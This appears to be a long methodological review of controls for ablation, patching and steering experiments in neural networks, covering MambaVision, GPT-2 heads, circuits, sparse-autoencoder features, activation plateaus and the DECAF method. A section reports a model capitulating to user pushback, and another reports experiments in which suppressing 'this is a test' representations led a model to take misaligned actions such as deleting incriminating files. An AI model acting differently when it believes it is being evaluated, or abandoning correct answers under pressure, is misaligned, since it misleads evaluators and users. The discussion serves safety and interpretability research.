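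MambaVision-T classifies 82.19% of the images correctly. Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, with an average of 0.49 for attention blocks and 0.18 for Mamba blocks. Across the 12 blocks, the damage from removal had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the damage from the shuffled nulls, so the larger average drop for attention blocks may not mean that the model relies on them more.

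The average content effect was −0.016 points. Since a non-significant difference doesn't show that two quantities are equal, the researchers used an equivalence test. They chose a margin of ±0.10 points after a pilot with one permutation per block and before the main runs. The 90% interval, from −0.044 to +0.016, lies well inside that margin. Only one block had a significant content effect (+0.19 points) after correction for multiple tests.

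The control can change the conclusion drawn from an ablation, as it does for L2B4, the block with the largest ablation damage. Ablating L2B4 reduced performance by 1.13 points, while the shuffled null reduced it by 1.29 on average and the sign-flip null by 1.35, so perturbations without the block's content did at least as much harm. This block also received the largest perturbation relative to the residual stream, but size alone doesn't explain the differences between blocks. Two ablations with a relative size of about 0.19 reduced performance by 0.58 points at an attention block and 0.08 at a Mamba block. Within each stage of MambaVision, the Mamba blocks all come before the attention blocks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of position.

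The log-probability of the correct class differed significantly between real and null perturbations at almost every block, sometimes in the opposite direction to accuracy. At the last attention block, the ablation reduced accuracy more than the null did, but the null reduced the log-probability more. The researchers therefore also used the rank of the correct class among the 1,000 logits, which stays the same if every logit grows or shrinks by the same factor. At L2B4, the ablation raised $\log(1+\text{rank})$ by 0.0238, compared with 0.0235 for the shuffled null and 0.0229 for the sign-flip null. The differences in log-probability seem to have been mostly changes in confidence, the same kind of distortion by the output layer that makes a constant effect look variable.

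### Whether the control can find content

A control that always agreed with the ablation would be useless, so the researchers ran the same test on two image classifiers that have only attention blocks. DeiT-Small has 12 layers at the same resolution, and Swin-T, like MambaVision, has four stages of decreasing resolution.

| Model | Mean damage per block | Average content effect | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share, accuracy | Content share, rank |
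|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The test does detect content, since real ablations reduce performance by up to 4.2 points more than their nulls in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. Yet the average content effects in these models are also close to zero, because large positive effects in some blocks offset large negative effects in others. The near-zero average in MambaVision would therefore mean little without the results for each block.

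After scaling by damage, MambaVision's content share, measured by accuracy, is about the same as Swin-T's, so the absolute content effects differ mostly because losing any one block does little damage to MambaVision. MambaVision's estimates are much noisier. In the B model, sampling noise alone would produce an uncorrected share of 0.32, and the interval for the reported 0.25 runs from 0.00 to 0.46.

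DeiT-Small's share of 0.91 also needs some care, because part of it reflects an unusually destructive null. In the first layer, the shuffled null reduced performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. The square of this difference, the content effect, is more than four times as large as at any layer where the real ablation did more damage.

The researchers averaged each shuffled null over ten permutations and found single draws unreliable. Three blocks of MambaVision-B had apparent content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one permutation, but between 0.00 and 0.09 with ten. In Swin-T's first block, the same change lowered the estimate from +1.65 to +0.32. The null damage there had a standard deviation of 1.32 points between permutations, so even an average over ten has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of permutations alone. Each additional draw takes only one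 more pass through the network.

The result also depends on the reference set used to calculate the average outputs. When the researchers enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels, the average content effect was +0.23 points with recalculated averages and −0.005 with the averages from the smaller images. The mismatched averages added an unnatural component to both the ablation and the null, which hid the difference between them.

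Real and null damage differed significantly in more blocks when images were corrupted by JPEG compression (four of 12), noise (four) or blur (five), but in none under altered contrast. Under noise, ablating some early Mamba blocks did up to 4.1 points more damage than the null. Under JPEG compression and blur, the null did more damage in most of the blocks with a significant difference. A small content effect on clean images therefore does not guarantee that the network uses the block equally little on other images.

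### Whether the control is itself unnatural

Shuffling preserves the size of a perturbation but may put a large value in a channel that normally has only small ones. If that does extra harm, the null damage will be too high and the content effect too low. This probably explains the result in DeiT-Small's first layer, and it could in principle have produced the near-equality in MambaVision.

The sign-flip null tests this explanation because it keeps the magnitude in every channel. In MambaVision-T, the damage from sign-flipping tracked the damage from shuffling across blocks, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and the average content effect under the sign-flip null was also close to zero (−0.005 points). The choice of null did matter in a few places. In five blocks, the top 1% of channels carried 11% to 29% of the perturbation's squared norm, and in four of these blocks shuffling did more damage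 than sign-flipping.

Resample ablation uses a replacement that the block really does produce, its output on another image. However, it makes a larger change than mean ablation. If $o$ and $o'$ are outputs on two independently chosen images and $\mu$ is the average output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|o' - o\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|o' - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|o - \mu\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|\mu - o\|^2.$$

The typical size of the change is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. Both outputs deviate from the average, and the change from resampling combines both deviations.

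Resampling ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did (0.96), and it did significantly more damage at seven of them and significantly less at none. The study takes this as confirming positional fragility, since larger perturbations should do more damage at the same sensitive places. That is reasonable, but the extra damage could also come from spoofing, because resampling inserts the content of the wrong image. Dividing the resampled change by $\sqrt{2}$ would match the sizes on average, but the result would be a mixture of two outputs, not a value the block produces.

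Neither scrambled null matches the direction of the real perturbation, and the subtraction depends on that difference by design. A positive content effect means that a perturbation in this direction affects the output more than one of the same size in a random direction. This may be only because later layers are more responsive to every direction in which the block's output normally varies, whatever those directions encode. To claim reliance on a particular feature, a researcher still has to show that the output changes in the way the feature's content implies.

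### Removing blocks together

In the MambaVision study, removing all the blocks of one type at once did between 3.7 and 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. The results for single blocks therefore may not mean that the blocks contribute little content, since self-repair and redundancy can make single ablations misleadingly mild. But a group ablation is also a much larger disturbance, so it needs its own control.

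Giving each block's null a separate permutation would make the control too weak. Two perturbations combine in the residual stream according to

$$\|\delta_1 + \delta_2\|^2 = \|\delta_1\|^2 + \|\delta_2\|^2 + 2\,\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2.$$

If two perturbations have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, their sum has length 1.73. Permuting them separately brings the expected cosine close to zero if their values average to about zero across channels, so their sum then has length about 1.41. A shared permutation preserves $\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2$ exactly, so the researchers ran a second group null with one permutation for all the blocks in a stage. The table gives the accuracy that MambaVision-T lost, in percentage points.

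| Blocks | Sum of single ablations | All ablated together | Null, separate permutations | Null, shared permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

Keeping the alignment made the null damage much larger, especially for the attention blocks. The content effect was still 2.10 points for the Mamba group and 12.77 for the attention group, more than half of the damage in each case. Across the three model sizes, the group nulls with shared permutations did only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. L2B4 and the other attention blocks therefore carry something the network relies on, although ablating them one at a time shows little sign of this.

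The results for pairs of blocks were less clear. For nine of the 66 pairs in MambaVision-T, ablating both blocks together did significantly more damage than ablating them separately, and each of these pairs had two blocks of the same type. The researchers tested the four strongest pairs with nulls that kept the alignment, and these nulls reproduced most of the extra damage. The real ablation did significantly more damage than the nulls only for L2B4 and its neighbour, by 0.84 points.

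The study found the same pattern for one mechanism inside the Mamba blocks. Each block calculates parameters from its input, and these control how its running state changes. Fixing the parameters at their averages in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, but fixing them in all six blocks lowered it by 1.14. When the researchers removed only the parameters' dependence on the image and kept their typical values at each position, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a fifth of the drop without any Mamba blocks. The corresponding shares were 32% in MambaVision-S and 28% in MambaVision-B.

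A modest effect like this could mean that the method barely disturbs the mechanism. As a positive control, the researchers applied the same code to mamba-130m, a small language model, on a task that needs input-dependent parameters. The model had to predict a random sequence of tokens it had already seen once. Its loss was normally 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). When the researchers held either of two sets of parameters fixed, this benefit dropped below 0.5 nats and the model copied nothing correctly. The method can evidently detect the mechanism when a task requires it.

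### Matched attention heads

To test a claim that particular components matter, a researcher can use other components of the same kind as the control instead of scrambled vectors. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this approach on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and found a problem in the ablation code that arises before any control is chosen.

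Each head in an attention layer produces a vector $z_h$. The layer joins these vectors and multiplies them by a matrix, which amounts to

$$\mathrm{output} = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} z_h.$$

To remove one head, a researcher must set $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. Existing code that Huang audited zeroed a slice of the finished output, where every coordinate already contains contributions from all the heads. That removes a little of each head and leaves most of the intended one intact. Huang applied both methods to all 144 heads and measured the effects. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

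In the copying task, GPT-2 received a sequence of four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It was right 99.5% of the time, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. On a comparison task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it was never right, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

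Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 nats for another 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. No random set had as large an average effect as the chosen heads, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws allow.

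These controls match the number of heads and their layers, but not the size of the vectors the heads add to the residual stream. Four of the chosen heads are in the first two layers. If those four add larger vectors than their neighbours, a large effect might come from vector size rather than copying. A scrambled perturbation at each head would help test this.

Huang's test of task specificity suggests some general disruption. Intervening on the same five heads also lowered the log-probability on arithmetic, though the drop was 0.139 nats larger on copying. Compared with random sets of heads, that difference had a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the chosen heads passed the specificity test with a p-value of 0.001.

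The measure may have made the effect in GPT-2 look less specific than it was. Log-probability, like the loss, changes by about $1-p$ times the change in the correct answer's logit, where $p$ is that answer's probability. The average log-probability of −0.83 on copying corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.44, so the factor is roughly 0.56, while on arithmetic it is close to 1. The same reduction in the correct logit would look nearly twice as large on arithmetic, which GPT-2 can't do, as on copying. Reporting the change in logits as well would show whether this affected the result.

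### Circuits for other tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extends the comparison from heads to whole circuits, across six tasks and five language models. For each task, the researchers collected the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for individual prompts. They compared the model's accuracy after ablating this set with its accuracy after ablating a random set of other components, matched in size and mix of component types. They measured necessity as the difference between these accuracies divided by the intact model's accuracy. This measure was clearly positive for five of the six tasks when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks.

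Matching the mix of component types is difficult when a circuit contains most of the model's components of one type. In the two Gemma 2 models, the circuits found with EAP-IG were more than 90% MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, and a circuit for one prompt contained about 23 components, which leaves few MLP blocks for a matched control.

A circuit from another task is a more demanding comparison than a random set of components because its components matter to the model's performance, so it controls for general importance as well as size. The table gives the specificity gap, which is the accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

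| Units in the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks passed the random control but were hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, higher than the 0.23 between the circuits that the two methods found for the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating the components found in its circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

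Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, a median of 3.9% of the neurons in a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's shared set, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like the neuron circuits. A model may use the same general operations for many tasks, so a circuit isn't necessarily faulty because tasks share it. But when tasks share a circuit, a large drop in accuracy, even one larger than the drop from a random control, is weak evidence about how the model performs one task in particular.

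### Matching the place as well as the size

Researchers using sparse autoencoders can lose control of where a perturbation enters the network without noticing. A feature is active at many tokens, and researchers usually ablate it at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the autoencoder, so two autoencoders with nearly the same feature may be tested at different tokens.

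Noël matched features between six autoencoders that Google released for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Pairs of autoencoders gave the same token for only 30% to 48% of their matched features. Even among near-duplicate features, agreement was at most about 60%.

To measure the effect of token selection, Noël trained six autoencoders, changing one training choice in each. All six started from the same weights so that a given feature would mean the same thing in each of them. Differences in features' relative effects across autoencoders accounted for 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects for Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% for Gemma-3-1B when tokens were chosen separately for each autoencoder. At shared tokens, the figures were 0.0% and 2.4%. Under another rule for choosing the shared tokens, the figure for Gemma-3-1B was 6.3%, so some of the reduction in that model depended on the rule. The comparison also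 covers only features that were active at the same tokens in all six autoencoders, which were 55% of those tested in one model and 35% in the other.

The size of the perturbation caused a separate problem, because ablation removes more where a feature is strongly active. The median norm of the perturbation was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained autoencoder with equally rare features of a partly random one. Ablating the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of ablating the others, measured by KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect after dividing by the norm of the perturbation. Both differences were statistically significant.

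Dividing the effect by the perturbation's norm assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the norm. For small perturbations, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the resulting shift in the logits, so this correction may be incomplete. Adding a random vector of the same norm at the same token shows how much a perturbation of that size changes the output there, without assuming proportionality.

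### Changing an answer under pressure

The same controls matter for claims about a model's safety, where a researcher may want to remove an unwanted tendency or find out what prevents it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies one such tendency, capitulation, in which a chat model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user objects.

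Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models on 568 questions. For each model, they averaged the difference between activations just before the model gave in and just before it held firm, comparing only replies to the same question. The resulting direction had to distinguish the two outcomes on held-out questions with an AUROC of at least 0.70. They then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer in three models.

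| Model | AUROC | Change in switches to a wrong answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, rejected | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, accepted | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, accepted | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Aamir and Bin Adil use the rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control. They argue that removing it would also have changed behaviour if the procedure merely disturbed models in some general way. But the control comes from a different model, which may be easier or harder to disturb. The interval for the control's effect also includes −4.8, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that difference, so the data don't show that one direction worked and the other did not.

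A better control would use Qwen2.5-7B itself and subtract, at every token and layer, a random vector with the same norm as the component that the real ablation removed there. Ablating a random direction instead would remove almost nothing, because the component along a random direction has on average only $1/n$ of the squared norm of an $n$-dimensional vector, and $n$ is in the thousands for this model.

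Some of the evidence favours a specific effect. After the ablation, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer wrong answers and did not avoid the question more often, whereas general damage would more often make answers worse. However, an intervention that made the model attend less to any second message would also reduce capitulation. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model still corrects its mistakes when a user rightly objects, because such an intervention would stop it from doing so. Aamir and Bin Adil also suggest adding the direction to see whether capitulation increases, which is a good test that they did not run.

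### Inferring a user's expertise

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) did use a random vector of matched norm. They asked at which layer Llama-3.3-70B begins to act on its estimate of its conversation partner's expertise. The model played both sides of 28 dialogues about planning research. Its characters ranged from a school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level from the layer 8 activation with 0.79 accuracy, compared with 0.25 for guessing. By layer 40 of 80, the accuracy had fallen nearly to chance.

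Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of dialogues that differed in the partner's expertise and added the difference between their activations to one of the runs. They measured the result with a probe at the last layer they sampled, as

$$E = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_s - p_0}.$$

All three values are the probe's confidence in the partner's level in the source dialogue, which the patch imitates. $p_0$ is the confidence before the patch, $p_1$ is the confidence after it, and $p_s$ is the confidence in the source run. The effect was 0.01 for a patch at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. Patching the readout layer itself gave 1.01, close to the required 1. Random vectors of the same norm produced no comparable rise.

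The random control supports the claim that late effects depend on direction, but it is less helpful for explaining the absence of an effect at layer 8. A random vector has no systematic tendency to increase the probe's confidence in one particular level, so it would score near zero on average whether it faded out or persisted to the end. A better comparison would measure how far each kind of perturbation moves the last activation. Okamoto and Sarti measured this for the real patches and found that the movement began to increase sharply at layer 8 and levelled off by layer 32.

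Some increase with depth is also unavoidable, because a late patch leaves fewer layers to alter what it added. More importantly, the experiment measured the effect with a probe of a late activation, where expertise was barely decodable, rather than in the model's reply. Late patches changed about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, but the KL divergence between the next-token distributions was only around $10^{-8}$, so the patches evidently rearranged tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. The experiment traces how an activation difference travels through the network, but gives little evidence yet that the partner's expertise changes what the model writes.

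### Representations of being tested

Developers use invented scenarios to test whether a model will take harmful actions. If the model represents the situation as a test, its good behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal directions that seemed to represent that a situation was fictional or a test, and watched for changes in behaviour.

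In one set of 100 scenarios, the unmodified model never took a misaligned action, and it said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the chosen directions made such remarks less frequent. The model also took misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of scenarios for most directions, and in up to 8% or 9% for others. As a control, the researchers perturbed the model along ten random sparse-autoencoder features, using perturbations of the same norm as those for the chosen autoencoder features. These perturbations reduced the remarks less and led to no misaligned actions.

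This is good evidence against the idea that any perturbation of that size would make the model misbehave. The evidence is stronger for the largest effects than for the small ones, because zero cases in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The control is also weaker for four of the fourteen chosen directions. These four came from differences between pairs of prompts, and Anthropic did not standardise their norms, so a large effect from one of them could partly reflect a larger perturbation. The other ten were autoencoder features with a standard norm.

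Random features also can't settle what the effective directions represent. The directions might combine a representation of tests with one of ethical behaviour, though Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features referred to good or bad conduct. In one example, a model with a suppressed direction deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The system card suggests that the perturbation may have made the model act without considering the ethics or simply weakened its reasoning. Features unrelated to testing but strongly active in the same scenarios would be a stricter control than random ones, since suppressing them would also disrupt the model's understanding of the situation.

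The effect varied by scenario. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. On a test involving financial crimes, it reduced remarks about testing in some cases, but misaligned actions stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, the strongest directions increased concerning behaviour significantly more than random features did at the same strength. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to the same interventions, and Anthropic concludes that the final model's better behaviour came partly from its representations of tests and partly from unrelated improvements.

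## The size and path of the perturbation

A size-matched null compares two perturbations at a single size, so the result can depend on which size the researcher picks. If both perturbations are too small to affect the output, or both are large enough to wreck it, they do about the same damage whatever they contain. To avoid this problem, the researcher can plot a response curve, scaling the perturbation in steps from zero to well beyond its natural size, measuring the output at each step, and repeating this with the control.

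### Small, natural and oversized changes

Let $\delta$ be the difference between one site's activations on two real inputs, and let $g(\alpha)$ be the change in the margin when a researcher adds $\alpha\delta$ to the activation. Activation patching measures $g(1)$, the effect of a change of natural size. Gradient methods such as EAP use the slope at $\alpha = 0$, which describes an infinitesimal change. Steering can use values of $\alpha$ well above 1.

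Suppose two features have the invented response curves

$$g_A(\alpha) = 6\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3, \qquad g_B(\alpha) = \alpha.$$

| Measurement | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at zero | 0 | 1 |
| Effect at natural size | 4 | 1 |
| Effect at three times natural size | 0 | 3 |
| Effect at four times natural size | −32 | 4 |

A researcher using gradients would conclude that only B matters, while one using patching would rank A far above B. At three times the natural size, A again seems to have no effect, and at four times it shifts the margin strongly in the wrong direction.

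The natural-size measurement is the most relevant to reliance, but it doesn't show how quickly the effect changes with size. Halving the perturbation for A reduces its effect from 4 to 1.25, so two pairs of inputs that differ in A by different amounts could give very different scores. The escape noise that Ren and colleagues measured is also only one point on a curve of effect against size, and the circuits that changed with the amplitude of the noise show how much results can depend on which point is measured.

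In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and compared the resulting changes in loss with gradient estimates. The estimates were generally most accurate for small perturbations and at later layers. The norm of a perturbation was only weakly related to its effect, which could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction.

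Changes that are too large cause a different problem. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which moderate steering favours the intended tokens, but stronger steering eventually collapses the output onto a few tokens. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports a similar peak in steering a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, from English towards Mandarin. The share of Mandarin tokens was highest, at about 80%, when the activation was rotated by around 20 degrees, so testing only a much larger rotation would have led a researcher to underestimate the direction's effect.

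### Activation plateaus

Much of the work on response curves began with Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They wanted to test a prediction of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for so many features can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also causes a little spurious activity along others. A network that computes with these features must suppress this interference, for instance by ignoring small values.

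A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular feature directions moves each feature by 0.1. If the network filters out anything below 0.3, the perturbation has no effect. A perturbation of the same length along one feature moves that feature by 1, which is well above the threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore expected small perturbations of a real activation to leave the output almost unchanged, and perturbations along features to take effect at smaller sizes than random ones.

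One experiment ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text and rotated the last token's activation at an early layer, keeping its norm fixed. The output distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Rotations starting from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations changed the output immediately. KL divergence, the main measure, would make any curve look somewhat flat at the start, but the random starting points control for this. Distances between late-layer activations showed plateaus too.

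Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar curves in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. With prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. With "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training, while in models with random weights the output changed at an almost constant rate.

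On a plateau, the gradient is close to zero even if a natural change of input would cross the boundary and transform the output, as with feature A. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The MLPs respond more strongly near the boundary than near the real activations, and these differences multiply from layer to layer. If each layer scaled a small change by 0.8 on the plateau and by 1.2 at the boundary, ten layers would scale it by 0.11 on the plateau and by 6.2 at the boundary. An early site can therefore seem less sensitive than a late one because more layers follow it, so researchers should compare sites at several perturbation sizes.

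Plateaus are weak evidence for superposition. In a reply to Heimersheim and Mendel's post, a reader named Lawrence argued that plateaus would appear in any model that gives correct answers and reads information along particular directions, because correct answers seldom depend on small variations in the input. Heimersheim accepted that the results couldn't distinguish a model with superposition from one without it, but said the model must still have some mechanism for suppressing small changes.

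That mechanism also makes large perturbations harder to interpret. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) inserted synthetic activations into several models with about 8 billion parameters. At many layers, the norms of the more realistic synthetic activations shrank while those of natural activations grew, but the difference faded over later layers. They interpret this as the network moving the synthetic activations towards regions that natural ones occupy. If so, coherent text after steering is poor evidence that the steered activation was natural, because later layers may have corrected it.

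The same study offers a possible check on whether an activation is off-distribution. The path between two natural activations usually had a barrier, a stretch where the output of a group of layers changed especially fast. Pairs of synthetic activations usually had no barrier, and barrier height separated natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996.

### Sensitive directions

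The evidence on the 2024 prediction about features is more complicated. Heimersheim and Mendel had no confirmed feature directions, so they used the direction from one real activation towards another, which should combine a limited number of features. Shorter perturbations were enough to change the output in these directions than towards random points. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. The change in output rose most steeply at an average perturbation length of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random points.

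Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the design. The direction from a base activation to a target is $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$, so moving along it also removes part of the original activation. When they replaced this direction with the difference between two unrelated activations, the gap between real and random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying that the baseline might explain much of the result. However, the base activation was subtracted for both real and random directions in the original experiment, so the subtraction can't explain the gap by itself, and its effect must have depended on the target.

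Olmo and colleagues measured gradients and got a different result. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss was steeper along differences between real activations than along random directions with matched covariance. This is compatible with the result from Lee and Heimersheim, who measured KL divergence over finite distances. The slope of the KL divergence is zero at the starting point in every direction, so the two groups measured different parts of the response.

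*Finding features in transformers* later used better candidates for features, taking the average difference between activations on 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same text. In Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, rotating activations towards these contrastive directions took effect at much smaller angles than rotating them towards random ones, while most sparse-autoencoder directions behaved like random ones. But the tested prompts came from one side of each contrast. Rotating an English prompt's activations towards Mandarin also removes some of their English content, so the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified may have contributed to the contrastive result.

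Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used general web text instead and asked whether a model responds more to single features than to mixtures of them. For two directions that take effect at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they fitted the angle $\theta$ at which a mixture takes effect with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^p = 1,$$

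where $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the mixture. If $p = 2$, only the overall size of the perturbation matters once each direction is rescaled by its own sensitivity. If $p$ is larger, a mixture has to go further than a single direction.

In Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for contrastive directions (95% interval 2.29 to 2.62) and 2.28 for strongly active sparse-autoencoder directions. Three types of control direction averaged between 2.03 and 2.05. One control was the average difference between randomly paired activations, so it differed from the contrastive directions only in meaning. The contrastive result held in five other models.

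The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must go further than either direction alone to have the same effect, by a factor of about $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. At the median exponent of 2.30, that is about 5% further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect candidate directions lower the exponent, and true features in a toy model gave values of 3 to 3.4. In preliminary experiments, searching for high exponents also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 may help identify a candidate, but it doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the model relies on it.

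### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

A response can also reverse or disappear along the path, which an average of absolute changes would hide. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, sorts such responses by comparing each stage of the path with its end. The method needs a pair of inputs, $x^+$ and $x^-$, that differ in one factor, such as the same object on two backgrounds. Both start from a common uninformative state, for instance a blurred image, and the researcher reveals them in step. If $q$ is the model's score for an answer and $t$ runs from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed), the signed response is

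$$r(t) = q(x^+(t)) - q(x^-(t)),$$

and the final difference is $d = r(1)$. The researcher chooses a threshold $\epsilon$ below which a final difference counts as negligible, then classifies the response at each stage:

- If $|d| \ge \epsilon$ and $r(t)$ has the same sign as $d$, the response is evidence.
- If $|d| \ge \epsilon$ and $r(t)$ has the opposite sign, it is contradiction.
- If $|d| < \epsilon$, the response is fragility, whatever its sign.

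Averaging the size of each kind of response over all stages and pairs gives $E$, $C$ and $F$. Every response goes into exactly one category, so

$$E + C + F = \mathrm{Abs},$$

where Abs is the average of $|r(t)|$, the usual measure of magnitude. You proves that no other rule satisfies this sum while keeping the same threshold and the same meanings of agreement and opposition. The proof doesn't show that a hard threshold is the right choice.

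Here are three invented trajectories with a threshold of 0.02 and equal weight on four stages.

| Share revealed | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.29 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% ($d$) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **Evidence** | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0 |
| **Contradiction** | 0 | 0.175 | 0 |
| **Fragility** | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

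All three trajectories have a magnitude of 0.20. In trajectory 1 the factor pushes the score the same way throughout, in trajectory 2 it mostly pushes against its final effect, and in trajectory 3 it has large effects that almost vanish by the end. The classification of trajectory 3 depends on the threshold. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, its magnitude would split into 0.1275 of evidence and 0.0725 of contradiction, with no fragility.

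### Tests of DECAF

Lei You first tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes in which a researcher can change one property at a time. Image classifiers learned to recognise an object's shape from training images in which wall colour usually predicted it. Across 52 checkpoints from eight training runs, the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape correlated at 0.936 with the accuracy a model lost when the relationship between wall colour and shape reversed. The 90% interval, from 0.885 to 0.961, allows for the checkpoints coming from only eight runs.

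Another experiment used 30 models trained on tasks where the effect of an object's colour stayed the same, disappeared or reversed in a new context. Contradiction had a correlation of 0.961 with how often the predicted labels swapped, compared with −0.036 for magnitude. The experiment also tested fragility by training some models to react to floor colour only in partly revealed images. Fragility closely tracked how often changing the floor colour in such images changed these models' predictions.

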